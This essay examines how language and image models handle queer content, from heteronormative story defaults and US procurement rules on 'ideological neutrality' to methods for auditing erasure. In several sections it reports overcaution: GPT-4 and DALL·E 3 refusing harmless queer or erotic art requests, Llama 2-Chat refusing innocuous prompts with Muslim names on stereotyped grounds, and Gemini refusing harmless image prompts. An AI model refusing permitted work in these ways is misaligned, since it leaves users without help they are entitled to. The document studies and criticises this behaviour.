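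Researchers could test this with OLMo 3. Finkley and colleagues tested the finished Instruct version of the 7-billion-parameter model, but OLMo 3's developers have also released the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues have already used these versions to see at which stage variety disappears. Researchers could give each version the animal prompt and record how often it uses "he", "she" and neutral wording. The prompt suits a base model because the model only has to continue an unfinished story.

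If the base model already makes nearly all of its gendered animals male, the preference comes from the original training text. If "it" replaces "she" during supervised fine-tuning while "he" stays about as common, that step has taught the model to avoid one gender more than the other. If both become rarer in proportion, the model has learned to avoid both equally, and any imbalance was there before. The test should include the Think version after its supervised step, because the Instruct version started from it.

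The same method would work for couples. Researchers could have models continue the line "At the altar, the nurse and" several thousand times at each stage of training and count the same-sex couples. The share might be 3% in the base model and fall to almost nothing after DPO, since preference training can make a common answer even more common. Or the base model might write almost no same-sex couples to begin with.

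If the share did fall at one step, researchers could test whether the safety examples caused the drop. OLMo's tuning data are public, so a group with enough computing power could repeat that step without those examples and compare the two models' stories.

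## Refusals and corrections met by queer users

A heteronormative default matters less if users can easily ask for something else. Chatbots always wrote a love story about two men when Gillespie asked for one. But queer users also want to write about sex and politics, or to use their own slang, and a model may refuse these requests or produce something much milder than they wanted.

### Thirteen artists with GPT-4 and DALL·E 3

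For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States unlimited use of GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 3 for five weeks. The group included poets, painters, sculptors and writers of fan fiction. The artists met online each week to discuss their experiences, and the researchers logged their prompts.

An artist who makes homoerotic work tried to write poetry with GPT-4. He found the language so coy that he called GPT-4 "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, it refused. Another artist asked for a queer poem and got lines about "hidden love". She asked for a version without shame, but she still sensed shame in it and had to ask again.

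DALL·E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, or 19%. One artist wanted a female sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau and blamed her rejections on bare breasts. Another found it harder to get scenes with women than scenes with men. Images critical of the police were also hard to get.

The 19% rejection rate covers everything the artists tried, not just queer subjects. Most of them seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art, and one person made about a third of the attempts. The researchers also found that words including "erotic", "kink", "lgbtqia" and "female" predicted rejection, while "male" and "safe" predicted acceptance. But they fitted a statistical model with 2,088 words to 2,092 prompts, only 918 of them different, so a few repeated prompts could have made a word appear to predict either outcome.

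One artist prompted DALL·E 3 with the word "intimacy" 24 times. It rejected five of the attempts, and none of the 19 images it produced showed a same-sex couple. He compared this to the "dull trauma" of never seeing people like himself represented. However, the result is weak evidence of a heteronormative default, because if each image had a 3.5% chance of showing a same-sex couple (the population estimate used in the story studies), a set of 19 would still include none about half the time.

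The artists generally blamed the restrictions on companies' ideas of what is safe for work. One accepted that he wouldn't want the models used for some things, but was shocked by how firmly DALL·E 3 enforced decency. Several found GPT-4 useful for cover letters, emails or code. When the artist who had wanted erotic poems used GPT-4 to plan an imaginary queer start-up, it suggested a quotation from J.K. Rowling, whose views on transgender people many queer people strongly oppose.

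Nobody in the study made the same requests about a man and a woman, so it doesn't show that the models treated queer sexuality more strictly than straight sexuality. GPT-4 might have refused an explicit straight poem too. But a ban that applies equally to everyone can still harm some people more. The same artist argued that erotic poetry teaches people things that the dominant culture may not tell them, which applies more to gay readers than to straight ones.

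### Consent in place of "safety"

Taylor and colleagues argue that developers should judge text and images by whether they harm anyone, rather than whether they are "safe". An employer may not want a poem about gay sex on an office computer, but the poem is not harmful in itself. They propose that users be able to opt in to lighter moderation, as they can on some search engines and social media sites. Developers would still need rules against harms such as sexual images of people who have not consented to them.

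This argument is convincing when the only person affected is the adult who asked. It is less convincing for images of real people, since the user can't consent for them. A school or company that provides a chatbot may also reasonably want stricter settings.

Opting in also wouldn't solve everything the artists complained about. A user can switch off a filter that blocks bare breasts, but the shame in the queer poem probably came from what GPT-4 had learned to write, which a lighter filter wouldn't change.

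### Queer slang and heteronormative questions

The wording of a question may also change how a model responds. Tint (2025), in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Mistral, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. A classifier scored their replies on 28 labels, such as "joy", "disapproval" and "neutral".

For the first experiment, Tint used 250 posts from X that an existing dataset labelled heteronormative and 250 that it did not. Tint also used 1,398 pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning, in which GPT-4o had judged one version to be more heteronormative. A sentence is heteronormative if, for example, it assumes that a woman who marries will have a husband.

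On the paired questions, all seven models expressed less positive emotion in response to the heteronormative version, and six gave more neutral replies. Tint's reading of individual replies suggests that heteronormative questions more often triggered safety behaviour, such as a reminder that the model can't endorse bias. If so, safety tuning sometimes leads models to challenge heteronormative language, which makes it harder to argue that the tuning simply enforces a straight norm.

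But the published examples don't clearly support this explanation. Gemma declined to suggest "mental games" for getting men to like you because that would be manipulative, and GPT-4o gave a guarded reply to a question about why people hate Hillary Clinton. Neither reply seems to be about heteronormativity.

Someone asked Llama 2 whether transgender people would be the same people if society reversed gender roles, and it replied that it could not endorse discrimination. A trans person might well ask that question out of curiosity, and would get a lecture meant for someone prejudiced.

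The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Tint describes the figures as standardised effect sizes, but the combined scores for positive and negative emotion equal the sums of the individual scores, which would not generally be true of standardised effects.

The second experiment was about queer slang. Tint collected 57 slang terms and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These formed a cluster, and Tint measured how far each question in 500 pairs from Quora was from it. The measure was Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of the cluster's shape:

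F(t) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here *x* is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the cluster and S describes its spread in each direction. In all seven models, questions closer to the slang drew more negative and less positive emotion. "Approval" also fell in every model.

This is weaker evidence about slang than it sounds. Tint chose the Quora questions at random, so few of them can have contained any queer slang, and a question may be close to the cluster because it is informally worded or about sex. The distance is also unstable, because 57 terms are too few to determine the spread of embeddings with 384 dimensions. The covariance matrix S therefore has no ordinary inverse, and the result depends on how the calculation handles this.

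Tint acknowledges that the study did not include other kinds of slang for comparison. A better experiment would include each question in plain English, in queer slang and in another kind of slang, and have queer readers judge the replies.

### Unequal refusals in Llama 2

Refusals that differ by group are easier to demonstrate when a name signals the group. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released in 2023 with unusually heavy safety tuning. They wrote harmless sentence openings related to known stereotypes, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to", and filled in names associated with different groups. They couldn't test sexual orientation or transgender identity this way, because a name doesn't reveal either.

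The model had the character fly to Hawaii when the prompt named him "John", but refused when it named him "Mohammed", explaining that references to harmful or violent acts were inappropriate. The researchers call this a "harmful refusal" because the explanation contains the stereotype. They labelled about 21,500 outputs by hand and counted harmful refusals separately from ordinary ones.

| Model | Refusals, Muslim names | Refusals, White American names | Harmful refusals, all names |
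|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 22% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 27% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 40% | 26% | 9% |

The older Llama 1, which had much less safety work, never refused, but 6% of its outputs were openly harmful, including the claim that Esther doesn't understand the language because she is a woman and a Jew. Such answers almost disappeared in Llama 2-Chat, so the safety work did reduce abuse.

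A toxicity classifier scored every output as non-toxic, including the harmful refusals, because their tone was polite. This illustrates what Wyer and colleagues call harm laundering more clearly than most of their own results. The evidence is limited because it compares model releases, and the two generations received slightly different instructions. But safety tuning very likely caused the refusals, since a model without it would be very unlikely to refuse to say why Mohammed boarded a plane. The stereotype probably came from the original training text.

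### The two costs of a threshold

With a lower threshold, a filter catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless text. The invented figures below are for a classifier that tends to score harmless text higher when it contains queer terms. Each column starts with 1,000 requests.

| Setting | Abusive requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked, no queer terms | Harmless requests blocked, queer terms |
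|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 500 | 6 | 45 |
| Medium | 690 | 23 | 115 |
| Strict | 840 | 67 | 242 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one stops 340 more abusive requests. It also blocks 61 more harmless requests without queer terms and 197 more with them. Queer users get the same protection from the filter as everyone else but face over three times as many of the additional mistaken refusals.

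Under the strict setting, the ratio between the last two columns falls from 7.5 to 3.6, but the filter blocks far more queer text. An auditor who looked only at ratios would wrongly conclude that the strict filter was fairer. The ratio also fell between two sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The 7B model refused prompts with Muslim names 11 times as often as prompts with White names, and the 70B model only 1.5 times as often, mainly because it refused many more prompts with White names.

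A developer could apply a more lenient threshold to text with queer terms. To get the 242 down to 67, however, the filter would have to let through more abuse containing those terms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the table, it would catch about 580 of 1,000 such requests instead of 840. Queer people are often the targets of that abuse, so they would lose some protection. A classifier that judged queer text as accurately as other text would avoid this choice. (A model that has learned to refuse has no visible threshold, but training can make it more or less ready to refuse, with similar costs.)

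Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how far refusals protect different groups from abuse. They wrote 41 groups into 800 templates for abusive requests, such as an essay arguing that a group is unfit for a job, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among sexual orientations, all three models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. Among genders, Gemini and Llama refused most often when the target was transgender men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

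Every request was harmful, so the models were right to refuse these and wrong to insult other groups more readily. They may have refused more often here because they are better at recognising abuse of transgender people, or because the word "transgender" makes them more likely to refuse any request. In the second case, they would also refuse more harmless requests about trans people. Repeating the test with harmless versions of the same templates would show which explanation is right.

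### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company had previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method bases rewards on the model's answer instead. An answer that breaks a safety policy loses reward, and more serious violations lose more. A safe answer earns more reward the more helpful it is, and a refusal that gives reasons and offers alternatives can also count as helpful.

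OpenAI's public summary *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a technical request about igniting fireworks. The earlier model o3 answered in full, whereas GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered general help, so the new method can be stricter than the old one. OpenAI reports that the new method made answers both safer and more helpful, especially on subjects such as biology, where the same information can be used for good or harm. The summary's examples don't involve sexuality or identity.

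This change could help or hurt the artists. A model trained this way might write a love poem that an older one would have refused. It might also write a tame poem when the user wanted an erotic one, which is what the homoerotic artist had complained about. Unlike a refusal, a tame poem doesn't show the user that a rule is involved, so they may think the model can't do any better. If developers replace refusals with milder answers, over-refusal rates will fall even if users get no more of what they asked for.

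OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a February 2025 version that endorsed "intellectual freedom" and was meant to list every reason a model should refuse. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would allow erotica for adults, which is close to what Taylor and colleagues recommended. Soon afterwards, a user complained on OpenAI's community forum that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again. This is weak evidence about the policy, because models often describe their own rules wrongly.

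The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026, is organised around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what a user wants.

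That could help with reclaimed slurs, but only if the model had been told or had inferred that the user was queer, and some users would not want it to store that information. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, so the revision alone gives little reason to expect very different behaviour.

Loosening the rules has drawbacks too. Llama 1's remark about Esther shows what a model with few safeguards can write, and GPT-5's partial answers may let through material that a refusal would have stopped. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o with 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52.

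A difference of that size could easily be chance, and OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect improvements it had made in early October. The test also did not count slurs, so it can't show how much more anti-gay abuse looser rules would allow. A fair test would vary only the strictness of a model's rules and count both the slurs the model wrote and the harmless queer requests it refused.

### Do 2026 models still refuse?

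Current models still refuse some requests for lawful writing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models for political texts and gave them short biographies of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of requests about abortion but 4.5% of those about Gaza, while GPT-6 Luna refused 17% of requests about abortion. In the Llama models tested, refusals also varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's race or political views, and by 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. The biographies did not cover sexual orientation.

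*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested Gemini and GPT models by asking them to edit photographs of people to match various identities. GPT refused at different rates for identities that included "gay" and those that included "straight". However, making someone "look gay" invites a stereotype, so refusing may be good judgement. GPT's refusals could also change when the same request was repeated, so a single screenshot of a refusal is little evidence of how often it happens.

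Neither study tested harmless queer writing, and no other 2026 test seems to have done so. OpenAI's lower over-refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra is an overall figure, so there could still be a gap between groups, like the one between women and men in GPT-5's refusals. So far, the claim that chatbots refuse harmless queer requests more often than other requests is well supported only for older systems such as Bard, and mostly by individual cases.

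A simple test would give current models several hundred pairs of harmless requests that differ only in whether the people in them are queer, and repeat each request many times. For creative requests, readers who didn't know which version they were judging would also need to rate how closely each answer matched the request, so that the test would catch poems that are tamer than the user asked for.

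### Letting users set their own tolerance

Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, propose giving users some control over what a toxicity filter blocks. Their system has two thresholds on Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1:

- Below 0.35, the user sees the reply as usual.
- From 0.35 up to 0.7, the system names the phrase that raised the score and asks whether the user wants to see the reply. If so, it then asks whether to filter similar replies in future.
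- At 0.7 or above, the system blocks the reply and the user has no choice.

The developer therefore keeps a fixed limit, but people who use a reclaimed word can allow it below that limit. The researchers tried the system with 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind and included 27 of them in the analysis. Each person had two conversations about identity with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, one in which they could choose what to allow and one with a fixed filter.

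Everyone who was offered a blocked reply chose to see it. When asked about future replies, they turned the filter off for that phrase 68% of the time, kept it on 15% of the time and postponed the decision the rest of the time. The average usability score was 66.8 out of 100 when people could choose to see blocked replies and 58.9 when they couldn't. But people found it harder to change the chatbot's replies when they had the choice. Chien and colleagues suggest that the option may have raised expectations that the system did not meet.

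The fixed filter blocked everything scoring 0.35 or higher, which is much stricter than Welbl and colleagues thought sensible for comments. One participant talked mostly about class because questions about race and LGBT rights kept producing "I don't know". The experiment can't rule out that people would have been just as satisfied with a fixed threshold of 0.7 and no questions to answer. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers did not ask whether any of them were queer.

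The design has practical limits for reclaimed words too. If Perspective scores an affectionate use of a slur at 0.8, the user can't allow it. Because users approve phrases rather than meanings, someone who allows a slur for use among friends might later see the model use the same phrase as an insult. The method also changes only the filter, so it can't help when the model has learned to refuse.

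## The dispute over defaults: Gemini's images and the US rule on neutrality

Looser filters don't change who appears in a story when the user hasn't specified the characters. To change that, a developer has to correct the model's defaults, which can also go wrong. Google tried this with images, and in February 2024 the results were so embarrassing that the company stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people.

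Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier, using the image model Imagen 2. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. People who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want every picture to show the same ethnicity, so Google tuned the feature to show a range of people. But someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have received exactly that.

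But the tuning also led Gemini to depict a range of people where that was clearly wrong. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. It appeared to refuse to depict white people, though Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had not wanted it to refuse images of any group.

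A request for a picture of Nazi soldiers doesn't mention race, but the setting strongly implies it. Developers therefore can't just add variety whenever a prompt doesn't specify an identity. A language model would make the same mistake if it wrote a story about two grooms at a legal wedding in 1950, half a century before any country allowed same-sex marriage.

Google's account is good evidence that correcting for erasure can cause the opposite error, since the company had no reason to invent the fault. It doesn't show how often the errors occurred. "Tuned" could mean that Google trained the model differently or that it added hidden instructions to users' prompts, so we can learn little about preference training from the episode.

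### The executive order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini. It also cites a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

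The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, and it advises the government to be hesitant about regulating the private market. Agencies may buy only models that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** When a user wants facts or analysis, the model must answer truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

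The order's account of DEI is broad. It includes distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as "transgenderism" and "unconscious bias". The order doesn't explain what counts as incorporating transgenderism. It might include arguing for a position on gender, using a trans woman's pronouns, or merely explaining what "transgender" means. The order doesn't mention sexual orientation. "Sexual representation" probably refers to the balance of men and women, but an official could read it as covering same-sex couples.

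For the wedding stories, the order's two principles favour whatever default a model already has. The truth-seeking principle doesn't apply, because a request for fiction isn't a request for facts. The neutrality principle covers only what developers do intentionally, so it doesn't cover a model that always writes about a bride and groom because it picked that up in training. A developer who deliberately added same-sex couples, however, would have to worry that an official might call this ideological, even if it brought the stories closer to the real share of same-sex weddings.

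Vendors can meet the order's neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, so a developer could probably keep its correction as long as it published it.

### What vendors must show, and where the rule stands

The White House budget office, known as OMB, issued guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from a vendor:

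1. An acceptable use policy.
2. A model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores.
3. Guides or tutorials for users.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask for more than the minimum information, such as system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of bias tests. The guidance sets no score that a model must reach. Large developers already publish much of that minimum, so the requirement may change little. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

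The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, then wrote a standard contract clause. Its early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order on one point, because it banned ideological judgements without the exception for those that a user requests or can see. The wording changed considerably from one document to the next:

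| Document | Names DEI as a dogma | Exception for judgements the user requests or can see |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | No | Yes |
| GSA draft, early 2026 | Yes | No |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Ban dropped | Ban dropped |

Companies had also objected to a later draft. One trade group warned that contractors who merely supply someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause instead asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

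That phrase worries Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. McSherry told Will (2026), for *‘Hallelujah’*, that it could mean very different things to different people. One official might see a story about two brides as an ordinary wedding story, for example, while another might see it as ideology that nobody asked for.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it to a large set of standing contracts on 6 November, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The softer clause did not repeal the order. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the two principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The OMB guidance remains in force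 until December 2027 unless the office changes that date.

No one has established that these rules have changed what models write. The order and the OMB guidance mainly call for documents, and neither requires anyone to compare a model's outputs before and after the rules took effect. The government may run its own tests, but under GSA's early draft it would not have had to reveal the methods. Outsiders could compare models released before and after July 2025, but those models would also differ in many other ways.

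### Four defaults for an unmarked prompt

Suppose that 5% of couples in a country are same-sex, and that a thousand people each ask a model for a love story without describing the couple. A developer could aim for any of four defaults:

| Default | Stories about same-sex couples |
|---|---|
| Match the population | About 50 |
| Spread evenly | About 500, or more |
| Stay neutral | None that readers can identify |
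| Ask the user, or adapt to them | As many as users want |

To match the population, the model has to sample each kind of couple as often as it occurs. The number of stories about same-sex couples would still vary by chance, usually between about 37 and 63. A model that always gave the most likely answer would write none, even if it had learned the same 5% figure.

The second model, which always writes a straight couple, is more accurate if each story counts as a guess about a couple picked at random from the population. It matches that couple's type 95% of the time, while the faithful sampler matches it only 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Across a thousand stories, however, the faithful sampler is more accurate, because its mix of couples is closer to the population's. A developer who rewarded the best guess for each story would therefore remove same-sex couples from the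 whole set.

Anyone can check whether outputs match the population, and this approach handles history well because it would make nearly all Nazi soldiers white. But someone has to choose the population. A Gallup poll found that 9.3% of US adults identify as LGBTQ, while the estimate used in the study of half a million stories put same-sex couples at 3.5%. These figures measure different things, and many bisexual people have a partner of another sex. A global company would also have to decide whether to match the population of the user's country, the story's setting or the world.

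An even spread makes minorities visible to people who read only a few stories. With faithful sampling, about 60% of people who read ten stories would see no same-sex couple, compared with about one in a thousand if half the stories had one. But the share of same-sex couples depends on the categories used. If the model divides its stories equally between a woman and a man, two women, and two men, two-thirds of the stories have same-sex couples. Adding non-binary people would change the share again. An even spread also gives a false picture of how common each kind of couple is, and a push for variety led Gemini to produce images of Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

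Staying neutral means leaving out names, pronouns and other clues to gender. This avoids assuming that anyone is straight, but it can make love stories rather odd, and readers may picture a man and a woman anyway. Neutral wording can also hide an imbalance, as neutral pronouns did in the animal stories. Neutrality is hardly possible in pictures, because a realistic image of a couple has to show two particular people.

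Asking the user works well when the answer matters, as with a speech for a real wedding, but it would be tiresome for every short story. Adapting to what the model knows about the user avoids the need to ask. If 5% of users want same-sex couples and get them, the total is 50 stories, as with faithful sampling, but those users receive all 50 and everyone else receives none. Gillespie argues that visibility matters for readers who would never ask, which is therefore an objection to adapting, even though the total looks fair.

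Google said it wanted Gemini to show a range of people for open prompts and to be accurate for specific ones, which combines two of these ideas. That seems sensible, but Raghavan did not say how wide the range should be. A developer could show 50 same-sex couples in a thousand or 500, and either would count as a range. Most of the disagreement is about that choice.

### GLAAD's case against neutrality

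The president of GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, writes in the group's *Build for Everyone* (2026) that "neutrality is no longer an option". GLAAD wants developers to represent queer people accurately in both training data and alignment.

GLAAD's report argues that if the training text presents queer lives as marginal, a developer who leaves the model alone has kept that view, not avoided taking one. It also quotes the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who argues that designers tend to imagine users like themselves, and so assume that people belong to the dominant group. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an uncorrected model is neutral by definition, but it doesn't establish what share of characters should be queer, and GLAAD gives no number.

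GLAAD's best example concerns a factual question. In April 2025, Meta announced that its AI would present both sides of contentious issues without passing judgement. GLAAD then asked the new Llama 4 model about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the model listed conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, among the approaches some people explore. GLAAD says all the major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned the practice.

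Here, "both sides" produced a worse answer than the evidence supports. The order's own truth-seeking principle would count against it too, so on this point GLAAD and the order agree. Whether conversion therapy works is a matter of evidence, but whether someone should follow a religious rule about sex is not. A model could state the medical evidence plainly and still help a user think about their faith. (This was a single reported reply, and GLAAD did not show that an earlier Llama model would have answered differently, so Meta's new policy may not have caused it.)

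The report is less convincing about current models in general. It cites a UNESCO study in which Llama 2 wrote negative content about gay people in roughly 70% of cases and GPT-2 in roughly 60%, and acknowledges that such findings are dated. It then argues that developers' secrecy means outsiders effectively cannot determine whether newer models have the same problem. But outsiders can test what a new model writes without seeing its training data, as *Unequal Voices* did, so secrecy mainly prevents them from finding the cause.

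### The conservative case

Conservative supporters of the order regard the corrections themselves as bias. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* defends the order as a way to keep ideological narratives out of the AI systems the government uses. It quotes the activist Christopher Rufo, who welcomed an end to buying systems that "default to black George Washington".

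They are right that the historical images were false, and Google itself called them wrong. They also have a good argument about power, since a few companies decide what a very large number of people read, and the companies' staff may share views that many users don't hold. If a company changes who appears in stories, users can reasonably expect it to tell them. The order's disclosure route addresses this concern better than a ban would, because it leaves the choice with the developer but makes it public.

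The argument is weaker if it implies that a model has a natural default that developers should leave alone. Even a company that never thought about same-sex couples has chosen the training text and the raters that shape its model's defaults.

Other critics object to one-sided moderation. Segrest (2026), in *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*, accuses GLAAD of seeking it. GLAAD asks that moderation stop hate and harassment without suppressing legitimate queer expression. Those aims are compatible, because a rule could protect straight and gay people equally from abuse and let both talk about their lives.

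Some evidence does support the critics. The models that Khorramrouz and Levy tested were more likely to insult heterosexual people than people of other orientations, and anyone who wants equal protection should want developers to fix that too. It is harder to agree on what counts as abuse. If a user asks for an essay arguing that marriage should be between a man and a woman, some people will see a religious belief and others an attack on gay couples. Measuring how often a model refuses the request can't settle how it should respond.

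### Putting accuracy or the user first

People who object to Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers because they put accuracy first must also object to a model that writes hundreds of love stories without one same-sex couple. Someone who cares only about individual answers could object to the pictures and accept the stories, because a single picture of a Black Nazi soldier is misleading by itself and a single love story is not. That position is consistent, but it allows a model to leave out any minority completely.

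Novelists also don't choose their characters in proportion to the population. Population shares are useful for checking a claim of erasure, but fiction doesn't have to match them.

The case for putting the user first is that the story belongs to the person who asked for it. Any fixed default will disappoint somebody, but users can ask for two brides or a bride and groom. The order allows this, since it exempts judgements that users ask for. Many people, though, will ask for a love story without specifying the couple, so the default still determines who appears in those stories.

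A model could use past conversations to guess what such users want. But GLAAD wants engineers to ensure that systems never guess or track a user's identity, and points out that more than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships. A wrong guess would be annoying, and a correct one could put someone in danger if the authorities obtained it. A safer method is to let users save a preference about stories, such as "vary the couples", without disclosing their sexuality.

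## How an audit could detect erasure

Whichever default a developer chooses for love stories, someone has to check whether the model follows it, and a charge of erasure must be specific before anyone can check it. Liu and colleagues' definition requires a stated alternative, and they list five other things an auditor must specify before measuring anything.

One of their examples is a program that summarises news articles. Given a report of a killing by police, it writes that the man died in an "officer-involved shooting". A better summary would be that police officers shot and killed him. The program's version isn't false, but it plays down what the officers did. Comparing the two sentences makes this obvious.

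The table applies all six components to love stories.

| Component | Meaning | Love stories about unnamed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the output omits or plays down | Same-sex couples |
| Object of analysis | The output to examine | 1,000 stories by one model, from prompts that don't describe the partners |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that the output should not repeat | Fiction that treats every couple as straight |
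| Base knowledge | What the output ought to reflect | The fact that some couples are same-sex, in the time and place of the story |
| Alternative | A better output to compare it with | 1,000 stories, about 50 of them with a same-sex couple |
| De-emphasis | How the actual output falls short | Fewer same-sex couples, or couples who appear only in the background or as "friends" |

The choice of target limits what the audit can find. In 2013, the British diver Tom Daley announced that he had met a man who made him happy, and added that he still fancied girls. Most newspapers called him gay, which arguably erased his bisexuality. An audit that counts couples by gender would also miss bisexuality. If a bisexual woman marries a man in a story, they are counted as a straight couple.

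Researchers often leave the alternative unstated. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and frequently had to guess it from the way the researchers had done their measurements. One paper took the probability that a model would name each country after words such as "I live in" and compared it with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why these should match, since the model's users may come from a quite different mix of countries. (The protocol that Wyer and colleagues propose for harm laundering has no step for choosing an alternative either.)

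Auditors can more easily agree on what a model should have written when the user supplies a text. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a story in which a woman mourns her wife, and the model calls the wife "a close friend". The original story shows what the summary should have included, so an auditor can detect the erasure from one output, without a population estimate. An audit could therefore test summaries and translations as well as new stories.

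### What each measure would catch

The next table compares six kinds of measure on three possible faults in a model.

| Measure | Never writes a same-sex couple unasked | Writes them only in coming-out stories | Refuses a request for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | No | No | No |
| Regard | No | Only if the stories are unfavourable | No |
| Refusal rate by group | No | No | Yes |
| Share of stories with the group | Yes | No | No |
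| Variety within the group's stories | No | Yes | No |
| Judgement by members of the group | Only from a large batch | Yes | Yes |

Regard scores can improve while a model writes about a group less often. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about same-sex couples and 20 portray them unfavourably. If tuning removes those 20 and 50 of the favourable ones, the share with negative regard falls from 20% to zero, but only 30 of the 80 favourable stories remain.

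Members of the group can notice things that no program was written to detect. But they need to read a lot of stories to notice an absence, because ten stories often include no same-sex couple even if the model writes about such couples as often as they occur in the population.

The share gap is the simplest measure of who appears:

share gap = share of outputs with the group − share in the stated alternative

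If 3% of the stories have a same-sex couple and the comparison figure is 5%, the gap is −2 percentage points. Averaging such gaps can mislead because positive and negative gaps cancel out. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) averages, across occupations, the signed difference between models' share of male characters and a benchmark. A model with 30 points too many men among mechanics and 30 too few among nurses would score zero across those two occupations, so an auditor should also report each gap separately.

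Entropy measures variety. If a fraction *pᵢ* of the stories falls in category *i*, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when every story is in one category, 1 when the stories are split evenly between two, and 2 when they are split evenly among four. It doesn't depend on which category is the common one, so a model whose couples were 97% gay would score the same as one whose couples were 97% straight. The categories also have to matter, since, as Rios-Sialer argues, diversity has no meaning until someone has specified which differences count.

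### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish much more about abuse and refusals than about who appears in a model's text. In May 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 Instant separately on several kinds of disallowed content. Its score for hate was 0.827, compared with 0.904 for the model it replaced, a difference that OpenAI did not mark as statistically significant. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives rates of safe answers and compares the model's over-refusal with that of earlier models. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

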